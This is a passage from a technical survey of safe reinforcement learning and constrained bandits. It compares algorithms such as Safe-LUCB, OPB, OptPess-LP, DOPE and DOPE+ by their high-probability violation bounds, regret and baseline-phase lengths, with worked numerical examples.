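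Failures also add up over many deployments. If a company starts 1,000 independent robots with δ = 0.01 each, about 10 may fail, and if each robot's actual chance of failing is 1%, at least one almost certainly will. For 99% confidence that the whole fleet is safe, the union bound requires δ = 0.00001 per robot. That raises the number of passes in the doorway example from 2,900 to about 4,300. Robots that share data or a faulty component can fail together, so the number of failures may vary far more than it would among independent robots.

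A smaller δ gives no protection against a false assumption. Liu and colleagues assume that the noise in the observed costs averages to zero and has thin tails, that the dynamics stay the same from one episode to the next, and that the baseline policy is strictly safe. Suppose the robot's sensor misses a quarter of all near-collisions and the true rate at the doorway is 0.32. The observed average will settle near 0.24, and after 2,900 passes the confidence set will run from about 0.19 to 0.29, which excludes the true rate. More data will narrow the set around the wrong value. A seasonal crowd in the lobby would cause a similar problem by making old observations misleading. In SafeOpt, a method for continuous problems, an invalid bound on the function's norm, which measures its smoothness, can also undermine the guarantee.

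### From expected violation to high probability

Many theorems bound only the expected violation, an average over all possible runs. *Markov's inequality* is the standard way to turn such a bound into a high-probability one. If a quantity is never negative and has mean M, the chance that it reaches M/δ is at most δ. An expected violation of 100 therefore gives a bound of 10,000 at δ = 0.01, and of 100 million at δ = 0.000001.

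The mean alone can't give a better bound than Markov's inequality. If 99 runs out of 100 have no violation and the other has a violation of 10,000, the average is 100. When the expected violation is √T over T rounds and no round can exceed the budget by more than 1, the converted bound is √T/δ. This is smaller than the largest possible violation, T, only if T is greater than 1/δ², which is 10,000 rounds for δ = 0.01 and a trillion for δ = 0.000001.

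A bound on the expected signed total is an even weaker starting point, because the total can be negative and Markov's inequality requires a nonnegative quantity. For example, the total could be +1,000 in half of all runs and −1,000 in the other half, with an average of zero. To use Markov's inequality, the proof must first bound the expected positive part of the total.

Zhang, Zhang and Mo (2026), in *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization*, take this route. In their setting, each round draws its constraints independently from a fixed distribution, and the learner sees them only after it has acted. The Slater condition holds with slack ζ. For m constraints, they bound the positive part of each constraint's signed total, summed over constraints, by

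C₁√T/(ζδ) + C₂m√(T ln(m/δ)),

with probability at least 1 − 3δ, where C₁ and C₂ do not depend on T or δ. The second term covers random noise in the observed constraints, and a concentration inequality keeps its dependence on δ logarithmic. The first covers the expected cost of the learner's choices, and Markov's inequality gives it the factor 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues describe reducing that factor to log(1/δ) as an open problem.

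However, Yu, Neely and Wei (2017), in *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints*, had already proved a violation bound of order √T log(T) log(1/δ) under nearly the same assumptions. Their algorithm keeps a running total Q of past excesses, which acts as a price on further violation. Q can change by only a limited amount in each round. When it is large, the Slater condition ensures that it falls on average over the next √T or so rounds. Together, these two facts make very large values of Q extremely rare, which lets the proof bound the mean of exp(rQ) by some number B, for a suitable r of order 1/√T. Applying Markov's inequality to this exponential gives

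P(Q ≥ z) ≤ B exp(−rz).

The right-hand side equals δ when z = [ln B + ln(1/δ)]/r, so reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.000001 adds only 9.2/r to the limit on Q. A union bound then extends the guarantee to every round. The proof still uses Markov's inequality, but it also uses information about how Q behaves during the run, which is lost in a bound on the expected total.

That argument needs slack to pull Q back down. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) removes this requirement by subtracting a small correction from Q in each round. The corrections keep Q stable, but Q then leaves out some of the violation, and the true total is the final Q plus all the corrections. The paper proves that the sum of the corrections stays small enough for a violation bound of order √T log(T/δ) + log^(3/2)(T/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ. This is still a bound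 on signed violation, however small δ is.

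## Learning with a known safe action in bandits, and why one is needed

A learner that must avoid all violations can start with a known safe action, but that action is useful only if playing it, or an action close to it, helps the learner find out which other actions are safe.

### Two worlds that produce the same data

Suppose a bandit has two actions and a cost limit of 0.5. The learner knows that one action is safe and has an average reward of 0.2. It has never tried the other action, which has an average reward of 1. Its average cost is 0.4 in the good world, where it is safe, and 0.6 in the bad world, where it is unsafe. The learner must pick one safe action per round.

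In the bad world, a single trial of the new action breaks the limit, so a learner that guarantees zero violation with probability at least 1 − δ can try it in at most a fraction δ of runs in that world. Until the first trial, all the learner's data come from the known action, which behaves identically in both worlds. Whether the learner makes that trial depends only on those data and its own random choices, so the trial is equally likely in both worlds. The learner therefore also tries the new action in at most a fraction δ of runs in the good world.

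But in the good world the new action is best, and each round spent on the known action adds 0.8 to the regret. With δ = 0.01, at least 99% of runs have a regret of 8,000 after 10,000 rounds, and the regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. More data on the known action would not help, and neither would a lower cost in the good world as long as the learner can't rule out the bad one.

The argument holds only if the guarantee covers the whole run. If each round only had to be safe with probability 99%, the learner could try the new action in a random 1% of rounds. That would give it about 100 trials in 10,000 rounds, which is usually enough to tell a cost of 0.4 from one of 0.6.

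### When no safe learner can succeed

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, turn this example into a general theorem. Their learner starts with some actions that it knows to be safe and a set of candidate cost functions, one of which is the true one. Suppose there is a set of actions P*, containing all the actions known to be safe at the start, with these properties:

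- every action in P* is safe;
- for every action outside P*, some candidate cost function agrees with the true one everywhere on P* but makes that action unsafe;
- the best action in P* is worse than the best safe action by at least c* per round.

Any learner that stays safe in every round with high probability then has regret of at least c*T over T rounds. Even if the learner knew the costs of the actions in P* exactly, it could not prove that any other action is safe, so it can never leave P*. In the two-world example, P* contains only the known action and c* is 0.8.

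A second theorem gives a test for whether a learner will get stuck like this. In each round, the learner has a preferred action, which is safe according to at least one cost function that still fits the data. It may have to play a substitute that is safe according to all of them. Sridharan and Yoo compute

V = (loss of the substitute − loss of the preferred action) − κ × (width of the range of plausible costs for the substitute),

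where κ sets how much lost reward the learner will accept in return for information. A poor substitute is worth playing if its cost is still uncertain, because the learner then finds something out. If for some κ > 0 the long-run average of V stays above zero, however the learner chooses its substitutes, then no learner that is safe in every round can have regret that grows more slowly than T.

The theorem assumes that losses stay the same from round to round, there are no contexts, and every unsafe action has the same loss as the best safe one. It also assumes a finite *eluder dimension*, which roughly means that only a limited number of measurements can each reveal something new. The result is asymptotic, so it gives no figure for a run of a particular length.

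The paper's example shows that an easy statistical problem can be impossible to learn safely. Each action is a vector a, its cost is f·a for some unknown vector f of length at most 1, and the cost limit is zero. The only action known to be safe is a = 0. Estimating f would be routine if the learner could choose other actions, but a = 0 has zero cost for every f, so playing it gives no information about f. A dose of zero in the dosing model of Dragazis and Pacchiano is uninformative for the same reason.

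Weaker requirements avoid the problem. If the learner in the two-world example may exceed the limit by a modest total amount, it can try the new action. By Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound over 10,000 rounds, about 725 trials give a confidence radius of 0.1 at δ = 0.01. In the bad world, each trial exceeds the limit by 0.1, so the total violation is about 73. Sridharan and Yoo prove a general version of this result for signed violation. Their learner plays its preferred actions directly, without substitutes.

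*Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) relaxes the requirement further. The learner may test unsafe actions freely, so it needs no known safe action. Only the action it recommends at the end has to satisfy the constraint, to within a small tolerance. The learner can also skip some measurements, because it does not need to know the reward precisely for an action that is far over the limit, or the cost precisely for an action whose reward is clearly poor.

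### Inferring costs from nearby actions

A learner that must be safe in every round can still make progress if the costs of different actions are related. In the simplest case, the known safe action has a different cost in each of the two worlds. If it cost 0.1 in the good world and 0.2 in the bad one, about 2,900 rounds would give a confidence radius of 0.05, enough to tell the worlds apart. The regret in the good world would be about 2,300 instead of 8,000. For a finite set of actions, Sridharan and Yoo assume that any two candidate cost functions differ by at least Δ₀ on some action known to be safe. Their regret bound contains a factor of 1/Δ₀.

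Linear costs provide this kind of link between actions. Suppose a radio transmitter can use any power x from 0 to 1, and its expected interference is μx, where μ is unknown but at most 1. The limit is again 0.5. Every power up to 0.5 is safe whatever μ is, while full power produces expected interference of 0.4 in the good world and 0.6 in the bad one. At half power, the expected interference is 0.2 in the good world and 0.3 in the bad one, so the learner can tell the two worlds apart without risking a violation.

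The learner can also increase the power before it has identified which world it is in. After 725 rounds at half power in the good world, the estimated cost at that power will be about 0.2, with a confidence radius of 0.1. The highest plausible value of μ is then about 0.6, so any power up to 0.83 is safe.

Trying an action is less informative the further it is from the actions of interest. At a power of 0.1, the two worlds differ by only 0.02, so the learner needs 25 times as many rounds to tell them apart as at half power, and at zero power it can't tell them apart at all. The transmitter problem is solvable because the limit of 0.5 allows small positive powers, whereas the limit of zero in Sridharan and Yoo's example leaves no margin around a = 0.

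### Randomizing between a known and a new action

If the constraint applies only to the expected cost of the learner's policy, the learner can also try a new action occasionally, as the robot did with the lobby. Suppose the known action has a cost of 0.1 and the new action's cost could be as high as 1. The learner can then play the new action with any probability

p ≤ (0.5 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.44.

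The numerator is the slack of the known action. The table shows how p can increase as the learner's upper limit on the new action's cost falls, and how much smaller p must be if the known action has a cost of 0.45.

| Highest plausible cost of the new action | Largest p, known action costs 0.1 | Largest p, known action costs 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 44% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 57% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 33% |
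| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

With a known cost of 0.1, the learner makes 725 trials within about 1,630 rounds. In the good world, its upper limit on the new action's cost will by then be close to 0.5, so it can play the new action nearly all the time. Its regret up to that point is at most about 725, compared with 8,000 for a learner that always plays the known action. If the known action had a cost of exactly 0.5, no positive p would be safe in the bad world, and the two-world argument would apply again.

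### Safe-LUCB

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, rely on linear structure and require every chosen action to be safe. An action is a vector x with expected loss μ·x, and it must satisfy μ·Bx ≤ c. The learner knows the matrix B and the positive limit c, but not μ. It observes noisy losses and never sees the constraint value. Because the same μ determines both, it can work out the constraint from the losses. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, works as follows:

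1. Find the actions that are safe for every μ of length at most S, where S is a known bound. These are the actions for which Bx has length at most c/S.
2. Play random actions from this set for T′ rounds, so that the data cover every direction.
3. In each later round, estimate μ by least squares and build a confidence set around the estimate.
4. Keep only the actions that satisfy the constraint for every μ in the confidence set. This is the *pessimistic safe set*.
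5. From that set, play the action with the lowest loss under the most favourable μ in the confidence set.

As with OptPess-LP, safety follows directly from the confidence sets. The regret is harder to bound. Standard proofs for optimistic algorithms require the chosen action to look at least as good as the best action really is. This is guaranteed if the algorithm can choose the best action, but the pessimistic safe set may exclude it. Amani and colleagues call the resulting loss the "regret of safety".

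The size of this loss depends on the *safety gap*, Δ = c − μ·Bx*, the slack of the best safe action x*, not of the action the learner starts with. If the learner knows Δ and it is positive, exploring for order log(T)/Δ² rounds is enough to put x* in the pessimistic safe set for the rest of the run, and regret is then of order √T log T. If Δ is zero or unknown, the proven regret bound is weaker, of order T^(2/3) log T.

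The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two sources of regret. The T′ rounds of exploration add regret proportional to T′. They leave an error of order 1/√T′ in the boundary of the safe set, which may add regret of that order in each remaining round, for a total of about T/√T′. The two amounts are equal when T′ = T^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret over a million rounds is then 10,000, compared with 1,000 for regret of order √T.

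The slower rate applies in most cases where the constraint matters. With a linear loss and a convex set of actions, if the best safe action satisfied the constraint with slack, it would also be the best action without the constraint. The gap is therefore zero whenever the constraint rules out a better action. Amani and colleagues also tried a version that estimates the gap during exploration and stops exploring once it has enough data. It did well in simulations with a positive gap, but they give no separate regret analysis for it.

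They left open whether Safe-LUCB's T^(2/3) rate could be improved. Sridharan and Yoo reach order (d/b)√T, up to logarithms, in a related problem with d-dimensional actions, where every action of length up to b is known to be safe. Their learner chooses an action from the optimistic set and shrinks it towards zero until it lies in the pessimistic set. If full power looks best for the transmitter but only 0.83 is certain to be safe, the learner uses 0.83. It therefore collects data in the direction of the action it chose and needs no separate exploration phase. However, it observes the whole loss function after each round, as well as noisy measurements of the constraint, so the result does not directly answer the question about Safe-LUCB.

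### Staying close to a baseline

The best action is easier to reach when the constraint is a minimum level of reward. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) assumes that the learner knows a baseline action with an expected reward of at least b₀. In a clinical trial, this could be the best treatment known so far. The learner must play only actions with an expected reward of at least b, where b < b₀. The best action has an expected reward of at least b₀, so it satisfies the constraint with a margin of at least b₀ − b, and the zero-gap problem can't arise.

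They call b₀ − b the "exploration budget". Their algorithm, SEGE, explores by blending a safe action with a random one:

played action = (1 − ρ) × safe action + ρ × random action.

This is a single action partway between the two, such as a mixture of treatments, not a random choice between them, so the set of actions has to include such blends. If no two actions differ in expected reward by more than D, a blend loses at most ρD, so any ρ up to (b₀ − b)/D is safe. In the paper's simulation, b₀ is 2.24, b is 80% of that, and D is 2, so b₀ − b is 0.448 and ρ can be as large as 0.224.

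In each round, SEGE estimates the rewards and finds the action with the highest estimate. It plays that action if its lowest plausible reward is at least b and the data so far cover every direction well enough. Otherwise it plays a blend whose safe part is initially the baseline. SEGE replaces the baseline with another action once that action's lowest plausible reward reaches b₀. Its expected regret is of order √T log T.

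The safety theorem covers each round separately, so the designer must divide δ among the rounds to cover a whole run. In their simulations, Khezeli and Bitar used shares proportional to 1/t² that totaled 0.1, and SEGE stayed above the threshold in all 250 runs. An algorithm built to protect only cumulative reward fell below the threshold early on but had lower regret at first.

Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, require each action to earn at least a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's reward. Their main algorithm uses *Thompson sampling*, which draws plausible parameters at random and plays the best action for them, but it chooses only from the pessimistic safe set. It plays a blend only when that set is empty or when the least-measured direction has too little data to ensure that the set contains the best action. The algorithm plays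 blends in order log T rounds, compared with up to order √T for SEGE.

The bound on the number of blends can grow as 1/α⁴, so halving the permitted loss α can multiply it by 16. If the baseline's reward is unknown, the learner compares the lowest plausible reward of a new action with the highest plausible reward of the baseline, which raises the bound by a factor of about (2 − α)². *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* also covers a constraint on a separate quantity that the learner measures, but assumes that the best action does at least as well on that quantity as the baseline. This excludes the common case in which actions with higher rewards do worse on that quantity. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the same fraction-of-baseline rule to learners that work on several tasks at once.

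### Offsetting pessimism with extra optimism

When reward and cost do conflict, the best policy often uses the whole budget, and a cautious learner may leave it out for a long time. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, solve this for constraints on expected cost by making the learner more optimistic about reward than it is pessimistic about cost. In the version for K separate arms, called OPB, each arm a has a confidence radius β_a that shrinks as the learner plays it. In each round, OPB does the following:

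1. It sets each arm's optimistic reward to the average observed reward plus α_r β_a.
2. It sets each arm's pessimistic cost to the average observed cost plus α_c β_a.
3. It finds the randomized policy with the highest optimistic reward among those with a pessimistic cost of at most τ.
4. It draws an arm from this policy and observes the reward and cost.

Step 3 always has a solution that uses at most two arms, so OPB can find it by checking single arms and pairs. Playing the known safe arm, whose cost is c0, is always an option.

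The regret proof has to show that the policy OPB chooses looks at least as good as the best safe policy π* really is. If π* passes the cost test in step 3, this follows immediately. If it fails, the proof mixes it with the known safe arm. Let β be the average radius under π*. The true cost of π* is at most τ. Its estimated cost can be too high by β, and pessimism adds another α_c β, so its pessimistic cost is at most τ + (1 + α_c)β. A mixture that plays π* with probability η and the safe arm otherwise therefore passes the test for some η of at least

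(τ − c0) / [τ − c0 + (1 + α_c)β].

The reward estimate for π* could be too low by β, but optimism adds α_r β. If r* is the true reward of π*, the mixture's optimistic reward is therefore at least η[r* + (α_r − 1)β], even if we ignore the reward of the safe arm. We need this to be at least r*. Substituting the lower limit for η and cancelling β leaves

(1 + α_c) r* ≤ (τ − c0)(α_r − 1).

Rewards are at most 1, so it is enough that

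1 + α_c ≤ (τ − c0)(α_r − 1).

Pessimism reduces reward and extra optimism adds it back, both in proportion to the same uncertainty. The radius therefore cancels, and one value of α_r works for the whole run. With α_c = 1, α_r must be at least 1 + 2/(τ − c0), which is 6 when the slack τ − c0 is 0.4 and 41 when it is 0.05.

For example, in the bad world with a known action that costs 0.1, the best policy plays the new action 80% of the time, which uses the whole budget, and earns 0.84. Suppose the new action's radius is 0.1 and the known action's is negligible, so β is 0.08. The best policy's pessimistic cost could then be as high as 0.66, which is over the limit. A mixture that plays the best policy with probability 0.4/0.56, or about 0.71, and the known action otherwise is certain to meet the limit even under its pessimistic cost. With α_r = 6, the mixture's optimistic reward is at least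 0.71 × (0.84 + 0.40), or about 0.89, which is more than 0.84. With α_r = 1, the same lower bound is only 0.60, and OPB might choose something worse than the best policy.

Once the chosen policy looks at least as good as π*, any loss in a round must come from overestimating the reward of the arms it plays, and playing them reduces that error. With high probability, regret is of order √(KT)/(τ − c0), ignoring logarithmic factors, or d√T/(τ − c0) for linear bandits with d features. The same mixture argument works for problems with states, where the learner must also account for unknown dynamics.

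The full bound is loose at realistic run lengths. For two arms, a slack of 0.4 and δ = 0.01, it is about 31,600 after 10,000 rounds, although no learner could lose more than 10,000. It takes about 185,000 rounds for the bound to become smaller than the loss from always playing the known action in the good world. Pacchiano and colleagues tested OPB on four arms with a safe arm of cost zero. OPB stayed within the limit and approached the best reward, and its regret rose as they lowered the limit, which reduced the slack.

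OPB needs c0 as an input, but the learner can estimate it by playing the safe action first. This takes between 8 log(T²)/(τ − c0)² and 32 log(T²)/(τ − c0)² rounds. For a run of 10,000 rounds and a slack τ − c0 of 0.4, that is between about 900 and 3,700 rounds. With a slack of 0.05, the estimate would take at least about 59,000 rounds, which is longer than the run.

### How much a small slack must cost

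Some of this dependence on slack is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret better than order

max(√(KT), 1/(τ − c0)²).

For two arms and a slack of 0.01, the second term is 10,000 and exceeds the first until about 50 million rounds. In the lower bound, the slack appears in a separate term that does not grow with T, whereas OPB's upper bound divides √(KT) by the slack. These results leave open whether a small slack must slow the learner throughout the run or only near the start. Constraints that apply at every step of an episode have their own lower bounds.

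*Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026) gives a related lower bound for learners that receive quantum feedback. It uses two problems that have the same known safe action, with slack Γ, and differ only in their cost parameters. If a learner stays safe in both with probability at least 3/4, its expected regret in one of them is at least of order Δ × min(T, 1/Γ), where Δ now stands for the reward that the safe action loses per round. This holds even if the learner knows Γ exactly. As Γ approaches zero, the bound becomes proportional to T, as in the two-world example.

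## Learning with a known safe policy when the dynamics are unknown

A bandit learner with a known safe action can assume the worst about a new action and play it rarely enough to stay within budget. In a CMDP, the learner has to assume the worst about which states each action leads to as well as its cost. Algorithms that start with a safe policy can keep every episode safe with high probability, but they may have to run that policy for a very long time before they can try anything else.

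### How errors in the dynamics add up

Suppose turning left at a junction takes the robot into the crowded lobby with probability 0.5 and into the quiet corridor otherwise. The rest of the trip has an expected cost of 3 from the lobby and 0.2 from the corridor. If the robot estimates the probability of the lobby as 0.4, it underestimates the expected cost of the trip by 0.1 × (3 − 0.2) = 0.28. An error of 0.1 in the cost of the turn itself would change the total by only 0.1.

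Liu and colleagues add up such errors with a formula called the *value difference lemma*. For any policy π, the estimated cost minus the true cost equals the expected sum, over the steps of an episode, of two errors:

- the cost error, which is the estimated cost of the current state and action minus the true cost;
- the transition error, which is the sum over next states s′ of [P̂_h(s′ | s, a) − P_h(s′ | s, a)] × V_{h+1}(s′).

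P̂ is the estimated dynamics, and V_{h+1}(s′) is the true expected cost of the rest of the episode from s′. The expectation is over episodes that follow P̂, so the learner can calculate how often a policy would visit the states and actions it knows least about.

As before, let β be the confidence radius for a state and action, which shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. The cost error is at most β. The transition error is at most HSβ, because the remaining cost is at most H and each of the S probabilities can be off by at most β. With 10 states and 10 steps, the allowance for the dynamics is 100 times the allowance for the cost. Half of HSβ would be enough, because the probabilities sum to one and so their positive and negative errors cancel.

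### OptPess-LP step by step

OptPess-LP, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, starts with a strictly safe baseline policy and its cost c0. Before each episode, it does the following:

1. It computes the average observed reward and cost, the observed transition frequencies and the radius β for each state and action at each step.
2. It sets each inflated cost to the average cost plus (1 + HS)β.
3. It calculates the baseline's expected total under the inflated costs and the estimated dynamics. If this is (τ + c0)/2 or more, it plays the baseline for the episode and skips the remaining steps.
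4. It sets each inflated reward to the average reward plus α_r β, where α_r = 1 + HS + 4H(1 + HS)/(τ − c0).
5. Among all policies with an inflated cost of at most τ, it plays the one with the highest inflated reward.

Step 5 is a linear program. Its unknowns are the probabilities q_h(s, a) that the robot is in state s and takes action a at step h. The expected reward and cost are weighted sums of these probabilities. Linear equations make the probability of being in each state match the probability of arriving there under P̂. Dividing q_h(s, a) by its sum over all actions gives the policy. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the program has 500 unknowns.

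On the good event, every policy's inflated cost is at least its true cost, so every policy that step 5 allows is safe. The baseline's inflated cost may be far above τ in the early episodes, but the learner can still play the baseline because it is known from the start to be safe.

The threshold in step 3 is halfway between the baseline's cost and the budget. For the robot's corridor policy, with a cost of 0.4 and a budget of 1, it is 0.7. Once the baseline's inflated cost is below the threshold, at least half of the slack is free for trying other policies. Some mixture of the best policy and the baseline then passes the test in step 5, and the extra optimism in α_r makes up for the reward lost by mixing, as in the bandit algorithm OPB. With states, mixing means tossing a coin at the start of the episode and following one of the two policies throughout. The linear program covers such mixtures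 because some single policy always visits each state and action with the same probabilities under P̂ as the mixture does.

The extra optimism is much larger than for bandits. With a slack of 1, the bandit algorithm OPB multiplies the radius by 3 when it inflates rewards, while OptPess-LP multiplies it by 4,141 for a problem with 10 states and 10 steps.

### What the theorem guarantees

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that OptPess-LP plays is safe, and its regret over K episodes is at most of order

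H³√(S³AK)/(τ − c0) + H⁵S³A/min((τ − c0)², τ − c0),

ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term covers the episodes in which the learner plays policies from the linear program. Summed over those episodes, the radii of the states and actions it visits come to about H√(SAK). Each unit of radius can inflate the reward by α_r, which is of order H²S/(τ − c0), and multiplying the two gives the first term. Halving the slack doubles it.

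The second term is the cost of playing the baseline, at most H per episode. To bound the number of such episodes, Liu and colleagues use the fact that in each of them the baseline's inflated cost exceeds its true cost by at least half the slack. Over n baseline episodes, these differences add up to at least n(τ − c0)/2. But every episode also adds data, which keeps their total below order H⁴S³A + H²√(S³An). Both can hold only if n is at most of order

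H⁴S³A/min((τ − c0)², τ − c0).

For H = 10, S = 10, A = 5 and a slack of 1, this is 50 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At one trip per minute, the robot would need 95 years. Halving the slack to 0.5 quadruples the number of episodes to 200 million, and a slack of 0.1 raises it to 5 billion. Increasing the slack above 1 helps less, since doubling it to 2 only halves the number to 25 million.

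This is an upper bound, so the learner may leave the baseline much sooner. Still, the rule in step 3 is slow even in an easy case. Suppose the baseline and the transitions along its route are deterministic, so that every episode follows the same route. Each episode then adds one visit to every state and action on the route, and after n episodes the inflation totals H(1 + HS)√(Z/n), where Z is the logarithmic factor in β. The baseline passes the test only when this total falls below 0.5. For a planned run of a billion episodes with δ = 0.01, Z is about 37, and passing takes roughly 150 million episodes. This is more than 50 million because it includes the constants and logarithms.

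The regret bound is also loose for short runs. Without constants and logarithmic factors, it falls below the largest possible regret of 10 per episode only after about 131 million episodes.

### DOPE

The paper that introduced OptPess-LP did not test it in experiments. Bura and colleagues implemented it and found that it followed the baseline policy for long stretches, during which its regret grew in proportion to the number of episodes. They changed two parts of the algorithm so that it would explore sooner, and called the new version DOPE.

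One change is a tighter confidence radius for the dynamics. After n visits to a state and action, the radius for an estimated transition probability p is

√(4p(1 − p)L/n) + 14L/(3n),

where L is a logarithmic factor. If an action nearly always leads to the same state, p(1 − p) is close to zero for every next state and the radius shrinks almost as fast as 1/n. Even when the outcomes are very random, the radii add up to less than in OptPess-LP. Because the probabilities sum to one, the total of the main terms over next states grows with √S, whereas OptPess-LP adds up S equal radii.

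The other change is that DOPE chooses the dynamics together with the policy, taking the most favourable dynamics in the confidence set, whereas OptPess-LP plans with the estimate P̂. Planning with favourable dynamics could make an unsafe policy look safe, so DOPE adds H times the sum of the transition radii to the cost at each step, which is meant to cover the difference between the chosen dynamics and the true ones. *DOPE+*, a later version of the algorithm, starts from 2H instead, because the chosen and true dynamics can lie on opposite sides of the estimate.

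DOPE's regret bound is of order H³√(S²AK)/(τ − c0), a factor of √S smaller than OptPess-LP's. The bound on the length of DOPE's baseline phase is of order H⁴S²A/(τ − c0)², or 5 million episodes in the example above.

Bura and colleagues compared the algorithms in three small simulations, averaging 20 runs of each:

- **A ring of three states.** In each of 6 steps, the learner moves to the next state or stays put. Staying adds the state's number to the objective and 1 to the cost, and the budget is 3.
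- **Video streaming.** A base station can send packets by a fast service, which delivers one with probability 0.9 per step, or a slow one, which does so with probability 0.1. The learner tries to avoid an empty buffer while using the fast service at most 5 times, on average, in 10 steps.
- **A shop's inventory.** The shop can store 6 items and faces random demand for 7 days. The learner tries to raise revenue while keeping the normalized cost of buying and storing stock within 3.5.

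DOPE and OptPess-LP had zero violation in all three simulations. OptCMDP, an algorithm by Efroni and colleagues that is optimistic about the dynamics but not pessimistic about cost, violated the constraint in all three. It had lower regret than DOPE in the streaming and inventory problems, which gives some idea of how much safety adds to regret. DOPE's regret grew linearly while it played the baseline policy, then levelled off towards √K growth. OptPess-LP's regret was still far from levelling off in the streaming and inventory problems when the runs ended. The paper shows regret only as curves, without totals.

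The rule in step 3 explains why OptPess-LP starts slowly even with only three states. The baseline's cost is 20% of the budget in the main text, but 10% for some environments in the appendix. In a planned run of a million episodes on the ring, a baseline with a single fixed route would need between 180,000 and 230,000 episodes to pass the test. A baseline that visits several states would take longer, because its data are spread more thinly.

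Bura and colleagues also ran DOPE with baselines of different costs, and regret was only somewhat lower with those that used more of the budget.

### DOPE+ and a gap in the earlier proof

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism and Reward Optimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) identifies a gap in DOPE's proof. The proof assumes that the allowance for the dynamics never rises as data accumulate, so that a baseline that has passed the pessimistic test keeps passing it. But DOPE's radius depends on the estimated probability, and new data can raise it. Suppose 1,000 visits to a state and action have all led to the same next state. With L = 32, the radius for any other next state is about 0.149. If the next visit leads to a different state, that state's radius rises to about 0.160.

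Yu and colleagues repair the proof by using a slightly larger radius that depends only on the number of visits. DOPE's regret bound keeps the same order, but the new radius no longer shrinks faster when the outcome of an action is nearly certain.

DOPE+ also makes a smaller allowance for long episodes. DOPE assumes that a wrong transition can change the remaining cost by up to H at every step, which adds up to H² over an episode. But the remaining cost cannot vary that much at every step, because the total cost of the episode is between 0 and H. By the *law of total variance*, the variances of the remaining cost at the individual steps add up to no more than the variance of the total cost, which is at most of order H². Without this law, the best available bound on the sum is H³, which allows H² for each of the H steps. The allowance sums the square roots of these variances over the H steps,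 so the law reduces it from order H² to order H^1.5.

The regret of DOPE+ is therefore at most of order H^2.5 √(S²AK)/(τ − c0), plus a term that does not grow with K. A lower bound of order H^1.5 √(SAK) for problems without constraints also applies here, because every policy may satisfy the constraint. If the slack τ − c0 is a fixed fraction of H, the leading term of the upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of order √S. If the slack is 1 and H is 10, the factor is of order 10√S.

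The table compares the three algorithms for H = 10, S = 10, A = 5 and a slack of 1. The last column gives the number of episodes before the baseline passes each algorithm's pessimistic test. It uses the constants in each paper and assumes a baseline with a single fixed route and a planned run of a billion episodes with δ = 0.01.

| Algorithm | Leading regret term | Bound on baseline phase | Size of that bound without constants or logarithms | Fixed-route baseline, with constants |
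|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H³√(S³AK)/(τ − c0) | H⁴S³A/min((τ − c0)², τ − c0) | 50 million | 150 million |
| DOPE | H³√(S²AK)/(τ − c0) | H⁴S²A/(τ − c0)² | 5 million | 190,000 as published, 52 million as repaired |
| DOPE+ | H^2.5 √(S²AK)/(τ − c0) | H³S²A/(τ − c0)² | 500,000 | more than 10 billion |

DOPE+ has the best bound but the worst figure in the last column. Its allowance for the dynamics contains a term of 104H²S² times a squared logarithm, divided by the number of visits. Here, this term becomes negligible only after more than 10 billion episodes. The main part of the allowance has a coefficient of 8√H, compared with 2H for the repaired DOPE, so it is smaller than the repaired DOPE's only when episodes have more than 16 steps.

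The term in the regret bound that does not grow with K has not improved either. For DOPE+ it is of order H⁵S³A/(τ − c0)², which is 500 million in the example, the same as for OptPess-LP. The full bound for DOPE+ falls below the largest possible regret after about 55 million episodes, compared with 131 million for OptPess-LP.

Yu and colleagues compared DOPE+ with DOPE on a modified ring of three states. Each episode had 30 steps and a cost budget of 18, and the baselines were random policies with an expected cost below 15. One action had no cost and no reward, while the other had a cost of 1 and a reward between 1/3 and 1, depending on the state. Over 200,000 episodes, averaged across 5 runs, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE, and neither violated the constraint.

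This experiment shows little about how soon either algorithm would become useful, because the plots leave out the baseline phase and the paper does not report its length. With the constants in the theorem, the inflated cost in DOPE+ would still be above 2,000 per step after 200,000 visits, while the budget for the whole episode is 18. The experiment must have used smaller constants or a baseline phase far longer than the 200,000 episodes plotted. If it used smaller constants, the plots show zero violation for a version of the algorithm that the theorem does not cover.

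### Problems with too many states to list

A robot with a camera has far too many possible states to estimate a separate transition probability for each. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, replace the table of states with a *linear* model. It describes each state and action by a known list of d numbers, φ(s, a), called features. The transition probabilities are

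P_h(s′ | s, a) = μ_h(s′) · φ(s, a),

where μ_h is unknown. Rewards and costs are also linear in the features, and the learner knows them. Visiting one state then provides information about every state with similar features.

A linear program would still need unknowns for every state, so the algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, searches over a single number instead. For any weight λ, it can compute a policy that favours actions with a high value of

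optimistic reward + exploration bonus + λ × pessimistic safety.

The policy is a *softmax*: it gives every action some probability and the probability rises exponentially with this value. Before each episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the policy for the largest allowed λ. If even this policy fails the pessimistic safety test, it plays the baseline.
2. Otherwise, it tries λ = 0, which ignores safety, and plays that policy if it passes the test.
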